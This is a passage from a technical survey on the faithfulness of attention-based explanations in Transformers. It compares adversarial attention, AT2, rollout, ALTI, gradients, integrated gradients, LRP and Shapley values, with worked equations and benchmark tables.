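| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even outperformed a BiLSTM that weighted every word equally. So the attention layer finds words that are useful for the task. The test doesn't show whether the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, because a word can be good evidence for a label even if a given network didn't use it.

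### A counterfeit from a trained model

To train the adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

over the training texts. Here $\hat{y}_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the original model's predictions and attention weights, and $\hat{y}_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are the adversary's. The first term, the total variation distance, keeps the predictions close. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to push the weights apart, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

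With $\lambda$ set to 0, the new model was trained only to match the original model's predictions, but its attention weights still ended up close to the original's. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) was between 0.04 and 0.10, out of a maximum of 0.69. If the weights were an arbitrary by-product of training, they would probably have differed more.

With a larger $\lambda$, the adversary reached an average JSD above 0.4 on every task and classified as well as the original. How much F1 fell at higher JSD depended on the task. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.65. On IMDB, F1 was still 0.888 at a JSD of 0.69, which is almost complete separation. Equal weights scored 0.879 on IMDB, so this result partly reflects how little attention matters for that task. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but they think Jain and Wallace's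 separate search for each text considerably exaggerates how easy it is.

The adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple model, and on SST and IMDB they were much worse than equal weights. Anaemia was the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the few telltale words in such notes and to an adversary whose attention had stayed closer to the original's. They infer from the failures that adversarial attention lacks something that ordinary training gives the weights.

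Another possible explanation for the failures is that a BiLSTM can move information between word positions. The adversary may have attended to positions that were useful in its own network but whose words didn't help the simple model. If so, its heatmap would mislead anyone who read it as a map over words, as the maps from Pruthi and colleagues' models did. The simple model would then be a useful check on a suspicious map, but the result wouldn't show that maps from accurate models are generally reliable.

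### How much of the sceptical case survives

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients and removals convincing. Their argument also doesn't affect Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, because those tests compare rankings and don't depend on a prediction having only one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training confirmed that trained models can make the same predictions with clearly different attention. They say this should make people cautious about expecting attention to provide the one faithful account of a prediction. They add that attention may still serve people who want only a plausible rationale, which is a weaker claim than most users of heatmaps have in mind.

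An attention heatmap can be informative even if someone can find a different heatmap for the same output. The remaining question is how well the weights predict what the model depends on. Neither side's experiments with BiLSTM classifiers could answer this for language models with hundreds of heads.

### Learning which heads to trust

The strongest recent evidence that attention is informative comes from AT2 (Attribution with Attention), a method Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025. It starts from the observation that different attention heads give weight to different parts of the text. The researchers gave the language model Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model correctly answered 21 yards. While it wrote the answer, one head gave high weights to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of his three field goals,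 but two other heads gave their highest weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

AT2 learns how much to rely on each head. It divides the input into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or longer passages. Let $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s_i$, summed over the tokens in the source and averaged over the tokens of the output. The score of the source is

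$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

with one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head. If all the coefficients are equal, the scores rank sources exactly as an average over heads does, and training starts from that point.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sources at random, each with probability one half, by preventing the model from attending to them. For every removal they recorded the probability $p(v)$ that the model would still produce its original output. The vector $v$ has an entry of 1 for each source that stays and 0 for each that goes. The sum $\sum_i v_i\tau_i$ serves as the predicted effect, and the training looks for coefficients that maximise

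$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}\left(\sum_i v_i\,\tau_i^{(k)},\ \log\frac{p^{(k)}(v)}{1-p^{(k)}(v)}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and the correlation for example $k$ is computed over its random removals. The logarithm maps probabilities from between 0 and 1 to the whole number line, where a linear prediction makes more sense. The objective rewards coefficients for predicting which removals do more damage, not the exact amount.

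### Results and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly compared AT2 with a regression fitted to each example separately. This method removes random sources from a single input 32 to 256 times and estimates one coefficient per source from the results, without using attention. They regard its performance as close to the best AT2 could achieve. They also compared AT2 with plain average attention and with the size of the gradient for each source.

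They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and on questions about supplied texts. With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, they examined which parts of that reasoning and of any supplied text influenced the answer. They judged each method by how far the output's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and by how well its scores ranked the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as the separate regressions fitted on a substantial number of removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

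Training used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model over an input). After that, scoring an input took less than half the time of one forward pass on Llama, while the separate regression needs at least 32 passes for similar quality. AT2 therefore saves compute overall only after roughly 2,000 inputs, and running the removals directly is more efficient for explaining a handful of outputs.

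These comparisons somewhat favour AT2, because it was trained on the same kind of removal that the tests used, while average attention and gradients had no such training. But the test examples were new, so the attention weights must contain information about what the model depends on, at least when dependence is measured by removal. An experiment on HotpotQA, where each answer requires two passages from a set of mostly distractors, also supports this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model again. Its answers improved, and by more than when they selected passages using average attention or a separate regression with 32 removals.

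The useful heads are in different places in different models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) instead ranks heads by how much their output changes when the most relevant sentence is removed, and finds the top heads of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct mostly in the higher layers. No general rule can therefore identify the right heads, and the AT2 package on PyPI includes coefficients learned separately for particular models.

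*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images, predicting the effect of blocking a region from each head's attention to it. Its training data comes only from cases where the model answered correctly, which may be a weakness because people often want an explanation most when the answer is wrong.

### Limits of the method

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention weights capture only first-order effects and miss interactions between input tokens. If a model copies the gender of *rapport* into the vector of a nearby word and then attends to that word, the weight falls on the nearby word even though the information came from *rapport*. Adding up scores also can't represent the effect of removing statements from a text that states the same fact twice, because the answer changes only if both are removed.

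Attention weights are not specific to the token the model produces next. AT2 relies on these weights, so it can't show whether "report" made *il* or *elle* more likely.

The remaining limit is practical, because efficient implementations such as FlashAttention compute the weights as they go and never store the full table. AT2 therefore has to recompute the weights it needs from saved hidden states, though the running time reported above already includes this step.

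### Whether this vindicates the ordinary heatmap

AT2 supports the claim that attention weights are informative, but not the usual practice of averaging them over heads. Averaging is the same as using AT2 with equal coefficients, which worked badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In the field-goal example, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Earlier work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averages were nearly as good as the separate regressions for some models and very inaccurate for others. Someone looking at a heatmap can't tell which kind of model produced it without testing the effect of removing tokens.

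A map from a single head has the same problem unless the reader already knows that the output depends on that head. Choosing a head is easier when there are fewer of them, as in Voita and colleagues' translation model, where context enters through one layer, but someone still has to check whether the output depends on the chosen head.

Learned coefficients also do not correct the weights within a head. They scale all of a head's weights by the same factor, including those on tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, so they do not fix the weakness that the removal tests in *Contribution Weights* exposed.

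## The case for correcting attention weights before reading them

Researchers who want to correct attention weights accept that the raw weights mislead. They argue that this is because a heatmap leaves out the size of the vector that each weight multiplies and the mixing of information from different words at each position after the first layer. Researchers can compute both from the network's internals, so in principle they can correct the heatmap.

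### The length of the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The function $f$ applies the head's value transformation and then its part of the layer's output matrix. Since the output is a sum of the vectors $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, Kobayashi and colleagues propose using the lengths of these vectors, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weights alone.

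Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.7 to a separator token whose vector $f(x)$ has length 0.1, and 0.3 to a noun whose vector has length 2. Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.07 for the separator and 0.6 for the noun. The attention map is darkest on the separator, although the noun contributes more than eight times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that separator tokens had large weights but short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The short vectors are consistent with an earlier suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though weights were unrelated to word frequency. Within a head, vector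 lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so the correction is modest for most ordinary words.

Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German-English Transformer and compared them with human alignments. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 47.7%, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector gave 41.4%. Matching the source word to the token the decoder was taking in at that step, instead of the one it was about to produce, lowered these rates to 29.8% and 25.0%. The alignment program fast-align had an error rate of 28.4%, so only the vector lengths did better. The choice of token therefore affected the error rate more than correcting the weights did. As with earlier alignment results, this is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

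Recent work on other kinds of language model relies on the same reasoning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which concerns diffusion language models (these produce text by gradually refining a whole passage), derives a bound from the triangle inequality:

$$\|o_i\|\le\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\|v_j\|.$$

If most of the weight falls on tokens with very short value vectors, the head's output $o_i$ must be short. The layer adds this output to its input, so the head hardly changes the vector at position $i$.

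Correcting attention weights for vector length still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, so neither has much effect on the sum. *Contribution Weights* therefore accounts for both length and direction. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text received 0.708 of the attention on average but accounted for only 0.142 of the contribution. Correcting for length alone also reduced the first token's share, but by less.

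### How much the words mix

Correcting a single head doesn't help with the fact that its inputs are already mixtures. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT with gradients. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they defined the share of input token $i$ as

$$c_{ij}^l=\frac{\|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\|}{\sum_k\|\partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\|},$$

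which compares how strongly the vector responds to small changes in each input embedding.

After the first layer, a token contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position, falling to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token about 2%. The token at a position was always the largest contributor to its vector in the first three layers, and it was still the largest for 70% of tokens in the last two. Most of the rest of each vector came from nearby words.

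Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover each input token from its final vector, and it picked out the right token in the sentence 93% of the time. This supports the assumption, which Mąka and colleagues made for their pronoun heads, that tokens keep their identity through the layers. But a vector can be easy to identify and still consist mostly of other material. The column label "report" is usually the best single name for what is at that position, and it leaves most of the contents out. (The paper also proposes effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on a head's output.)

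### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deal with mixing by following the weights back through the layers to the input words. They average each layer's attention over heads to get a matrix $W$. Because a layer adds the result of attention to its input, they mix $W$ in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

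$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. Take an input of just two words, "report" and "it", in that order, and two layers with the weights

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the identity gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.36&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

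The rollout entry for "it" and "report" is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.3=0.36$. The raw second-layer weight is only 0.2, but the vector at "it" already contained some of "report" after the first layer, and rollout includes that contribution.

Attention flow treats the entries of $A$ as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so the two routes from "it" to "report" carry 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. In deeper networks the paths share pipes, and an algorithm has to find the largest total flow. It calculates this separately for each input word, so the scores need not sum to 1. Flow also requires a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

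Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared the scores with gradients and with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Score | Replacement, first layer | Replacement, last layer | Gradients, first layer | Gradients, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
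| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are clearly better than raw weights. But raw weights from the first layer, where the words have not yet mixed, do almost as well as last-layer rollout and require no matrix multiplication. In the first layer, rollout differs from the raw weights only by the added identity matrix, which gives half the weight to the residual connection. Adding it cut the correlation with replacement effects from 0.69 to 0.32, so this convention can do harm. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlations with gradients were only slightly higher for rollout (0.13) and flow (0.14) than for raw weights (0.09).

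These tests used encoders. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, where no position can attend to later ones, rollout and flow will favour the earliest tokens unless the scores are normalised to correct for this. The warning now applies to most large language models. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts rollout to language models that also process video. It replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one that favours heads that attend strongly to some part of the picture.

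### ALTI: distance instead of length

Rollout traces mixing but still uses raw weights, with all their indifference to vector size. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, combine the two corrections in a method called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). They build on a later decomposition by Kobayashi's group, which covers the heads, the residual connection and the normalisation that follows them. The output at position $i$ is then

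$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+\epsilon,$$

where $T_i(x_j)$ is everything that comes from position $j$ and $\epsilon$ collects constant terms. For $j=i$, the vector $T_i(x_i)$ includes the residual connection, so nobody has to assume that it accounts for half.

ALTI scores each part by how close it lies to the whole. With $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute entries of a vector,

$$d_{ij}=\|y_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1-d_{ik})}.$$

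For example, suppose two words contribute the vectors $(4,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, which sum to $(3,2)$. Measured by the sum of absolute values, the output has size 5, and the two vectors are at distances 2 and 5 from it. The first word therefore gets a share of 1 and the second gets 0. Under Euclidean length, the second word would get about a quarter of the credit, although on balance it does not move the sum towards its final value. Ferrando and colleagues chose the sum of absolute values over Euclidean distance because Transformer vectors often have a few very large entries, which would dominate if squared.

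ALTI finishes the same way as rollout, by multiplying the matrices of shares, $C^L\cdots C^1$, and reading off the row for the position that feeds the classifier.

Ferrando and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring words, from 5% to 50% of the text, and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall indicates more faithful scores. The results below are for BERT. GlobEnc is rollout with vector lengths, and integrated gradients averages gradients between a blank input and the real one.

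| Method | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Plain rollout, a correction still in wide use, did worse here than every gradient method on nearly every task. Adding vector lengths helped, and ALTI helped much more. In a further comparison that used Euclidean measures and the same multiplication across layers throughout, scoring by distance gave 0.300 on SST-2, and scoring by length gave 0.134. Most of ALTI's advantage therefore seems to come from taking direction into account.

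ALTI maps also varied less than gradient maps across ten copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Ferrando and colleagues treat this consistency as evidence for ALTI because the copies make nearly the same predictions. This evidence is weaker than the removal test, since faithful maps can also vary between copies.

### ALTI+ on translation models

A translation decoder uses both the source sentence and its own output so far. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extends ALTI to cover both, in a method called ALTI+. In each decoder layer, cross-attention adds information from the source to a vector that summarizes the translation so far. ALTI+ measures how much each source position and that vector contribute, then divides the vector's share among the earlier target tokens. If the vector's share is 0.4 and two tokens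 contributed to decoder self-attention in the ratio 3 to 1, those tokens get 0.3 and 0.1.

Write $C^l_{\text{src}}$ and $C^l_{\text{tgt}}$ for the resulting matrices in decoder layer $l$, and $C^{\text{enc}}$ for the ALTI matrix of the whole encoder. The relevance of the source words builds up layer by layer:

$$R^l_{\text{src}}=C^l_{\text{tgt}}\,R^{l-1}_{\text{src}}+C^l_{\text{src}}\,C^{\text{enc}},\qquad R^0_{\text{src}}=0.$$

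The first term is source information that had already reached the target positions in lower layers, and the second is what the layer takes directly from the source. For target tokens, the relevance is the product $C^L_{\text{tgt}}\cdots C^1_{\text{tgt}}$. All the scores for one predicted token sum to 1, so they show how much of the prediction comes from the source and how much from the target. In a concatenation model, the earlier French sentence is part of the target side, so *rapport* would get its own score.

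On a six-layer German-English model, the cross-attention shares from the fifth layer had an alignment error of 38.8%, compared with 41.4% for vector lengths and 47.7% for raw weights. The raw weights were concentrated on the source's end-of-sentence token, while ALTI+ gave it almost nothing. In nearly every layer, attention to this token rose and fell with the share that came from the translation so far. The decoder seems to put its weight there when it uses little from the source, since the weights must sum to 1 even then.

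In the last encoder layer, a token's own share was 41% in the German-English model and 47% in a multilingual model with twice as many layers, whereas Brunner and colleagues had found 10.7% for BERT. The models differ, and so do the measures, since ALTI leaves out the feed-forward networks that gradients include. There is no agreed figure for how much the words mix, and any map that corrects for mixing depends on the choice of measure.

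Ferrando and colleagues also tested ALTI+ by inserting an "unknown" token into the partial translation and keeping the cases where the output lost nearly all resemblance to the reference. In these cases, the source sentence's share of the attribution dropped. This is better evidence of faithfulness than alignment is, because a translation unrelated to its source should have a low source share. The multilingual model also had a markedly lower source share when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. The researchers suspect a similar detachment from the source, but say this needs more research.

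Neither method includes the final step that turns a vector into word probabilities, so each, like raw weights, gives the same scores for *il* as for *elle*. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes the broader objection that even transformed weights cover only one part of an encoder layer, and proposes a score for the whole layer.

### Words that count against the prediction

Lengths, rollout scores and ALTI shares are never negative. Liu, Li and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) that such scores can't distinguish a word that supports a prediction from one that suppresses it. Their example is a review that praises the service but contains the words "horrible garbage". The model classifies it as negative, and a map with only positive scores marks the praise as a reason for that classification.

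Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

Removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence, which makes $\Delta C$ positive, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. If the signs of the score and $\Delta C$ disagree, the map violates the test. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, masking it, and zeroing the attention to it. They tried nine methods on six tasks. Raw weights and weights multiplied by vector length did worst, and weights multiplied by their gradients did best in almost every case. The next table gives the share of violations for raw weights and for three ways of combining them with the gradient.

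| Score | Yelp | AG News | Visual questions (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method needs to identify the direction of a word's effect, but their figures only partly support this. Multiplying the raw weights by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it removed at least as many violations as adding the sign did. Much of the trouble with raw weights is therefore that they rank the wrong word highest, and a better ranking can fix some of that without negative scores.

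The test is also coarse, because it examines one token per input and counts a rise in confidence of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.4. The text models were recurrent or convolutional networks, and the only Transformers tested were for answering questions about images. Liu and colleagues say that the violations don't make attention-based explanations meaningless, and that removing tokens can distort the measurement.

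A supporter of corrected weights could answer that the scores were only meant to show how much a word contributed, not in which direction. That is consistent, but people often want to know the direction too. If "her" pushed the translation towards *elle* and *rapport* pushed it towards *il*, a map that showed the size of each contribution perfectly would be dark on both words and would not help the reader explain the mistake.

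Gradients can supply the missing direction, and *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) had already used them to make a rollout-like map specific to one output. It is less certain whether they do so reliably in large language models. *ICE* (2026) compared attention and gradient scores with random ones on seven language models and four English datasets. When it deleted the top-ranked words, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and score type did worse than random. Most of these used gradients, which often gave the highest score to a function word at the start of the sentence.

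## The case for computing attribution from the output

Correcting attention weights is worthwhile only if there is a good reason to start from attention. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova found no such reason for the purpose most researchers had in mind, and argued for attribution methods instead.

Bastings and Filippova start from the purpose of the explanation. In most of the debate over attention, the goal is to find the input tokens that mattered most for a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who wants to understand or improve the model. This reader needs a faithful map more than a plausible one. Attribution methods usually cover the whole computation from the input embeddings to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers test attention against gradients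 instead of simply using the gradients. Attention is not much more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network.

They accept that attention is worth studying for its own sake, for example to learn what different heads do. One study they cite with approval, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used an attribution method to measure how much each head contributed to the output. They also accept that attention may be useful to other readers. In an experiment by Strout and colleagues, people finished a task faster with supervised attention than with random or unsupervised attention.

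The argument shows that attribution methods have the right aim, but not that they achieve it. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular method and acknowledge that some have given unreliable results. The later success of AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned combination of attention heads, also weakens the claim that developers have no reason to use attention. But AT2 learns from changes in the output, so it is partly an attribution method.

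### Gradient times input

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as the score a translation model gives to *il* before the softmax (the logit), and let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. The length of the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. To estimate how much the token contributed, gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding:

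$$S_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i.$$

If $f$ were linear, this would equal the drop in the output when the embedding is set to zero. The method therefore relies on the network being close to linear between the real embedding and zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example where the gradient fails as an attribution score. The function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets a score of 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A confident model can likewise have almost no gradient with respect to inputs that strongly support its answer.

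### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect gradients along the way from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input. For each entry $k$ of the input,

$$IG_k(x)=(x_k-x'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha.$$

A token's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. This holds generally, a property called completeness:

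$$\sum_k IG_k(x)=f(x)-f(x').$$

Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and if the scores don't add up to the change in the output, the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough in most cases, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation system. In that system, the scores for the German word *und* fell mostly on "and", and those for *Morgen* fell mostly on "morning".

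Integrated gradients assumes that the baseline represents absence and that the points between baseline and input are meaningful. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They concede that these are not a valid input, but point out that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. The method follows a straight path from baseline to input, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths keep completeness and the method's other basic properties, except possibly equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that a few such properties uniquely identify integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness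 claims, and they offer other sets of properties that do identify it uniquely.

### Removing tokens

The most direct method runs the model with and without a token and takes the difference:

$$S_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ left out or its embedding set to zero. The method involves no approximation, but it requires $n+1$ runs of the model for $n$ tokens. It also assumes that the model behaves normally on the altered input. Sentences with missing words are rare in a translation model's training data, so the probability of *il* may fall because the input is unusual, not because the missing word mattered. Removing one token at a time also leaves all the others in place, so the method can understate the importance of tokens that carry the same information.

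### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. Suppose a linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i z_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and its output $j$ has relevance $R_j$. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set it out, input $i$ receives

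$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}R_j.$$

If one input adds 3 to a neuron and another subtracts 1, the neuron's value is 2, and a relevance of 2 divides into 3 and −1. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by almost zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Apart from the effects of $\epsilon$ and the bias terms $b_j$, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (conservation), so the token scores sum to the logit. LRP assumes that relevance should follow each input's share of the sum, which is a natural rule for a linear layer.

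Transformers contain two operations that aren't linear in this way. Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so doubling its input leaves its output almost unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show that gradient times input breaks conservation at both points. The failure is worst in layer normalisation, where the scores of the inputs sum to nearly zero whatever the relevance of the outputs. (If doubling the input changes nothing, the gradient along the input must be about zero.)

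Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. This makes attention and layer normalization linear, so the ordinary LRP rule applies. In code, this means blocking the gradient through those two quantities and then computing gradient times input.

The test started from a text containing only "unknown" tokens and restored the words from highest score to lowest. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as words are restored, where higher is better.

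| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film review sentences (SST-2) | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 |
| LRP, attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| LRP, normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
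| LRP, both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 |

Both attention scores were much closer to random order than to the gradient methods. This is good evidence for Bastings and Filippova's position, at least for classifiers. Nearly all of LRP's advantage over gradient times input came from the normalisation rule, and on IMDB the attention rule alone made the scores slightly worse.

If the attention weights are held constant, relevance flows only through the value vectors, so a word that makes the model attend to *rapport* receives no relevance for doing so. AttnLRP, a variant that Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half the relevance of each product to the attention weight and half to the value, then passes the first half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. The equal split is a convention, and Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance.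 Researchers still use AttnLRP, for example on models that process both images and text in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026). *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes that relevance should also go to the encoding of a token's position. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) had already extended LRP to encoder-decoder Transformers for translation.

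Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input. If a map should show what the output depended on, this is a defect, since the dependence is identical in both networks. It is less clearly a defect for a developer who wants to know how one network arrived at its answer, but LRP's rules still need a justification for that purpose. LRP scores can also diverge from the measured effects of removing parts of the input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this divergence.

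### When either of two words is enough

Attribution methods can disagree even when each works as designed. Suppose the output is $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, where each input is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is not. With both words present, the output is 1. Removing either word alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is enough. Removing one word at a time therefore gives both words a score of 0, although removing them together would lower the output to 0.

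Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share costs, avoid this by adding the words one at a time and averaging over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[f(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-f(B_\pi)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders of the $n$ words, and $B_\pi$ is the set of words before word $i$ in $\pi$. Whichever of the two words comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets one half.

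The gradient methods have no defined answer here, because the function has a kink wherever the two inputs are equal. If the second input is slightly weaker, they do have one:

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | undefined | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | undefined | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

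Integrated gradients gives the first word all the credit because of a small difference in strength between the two words. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with the minimum of two inputs, and consider the choice between their own result and the Shapley one somewhat subjective. The removal scores also correctly show that neither word was necessary for the output when the other was present, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the model used neither word.

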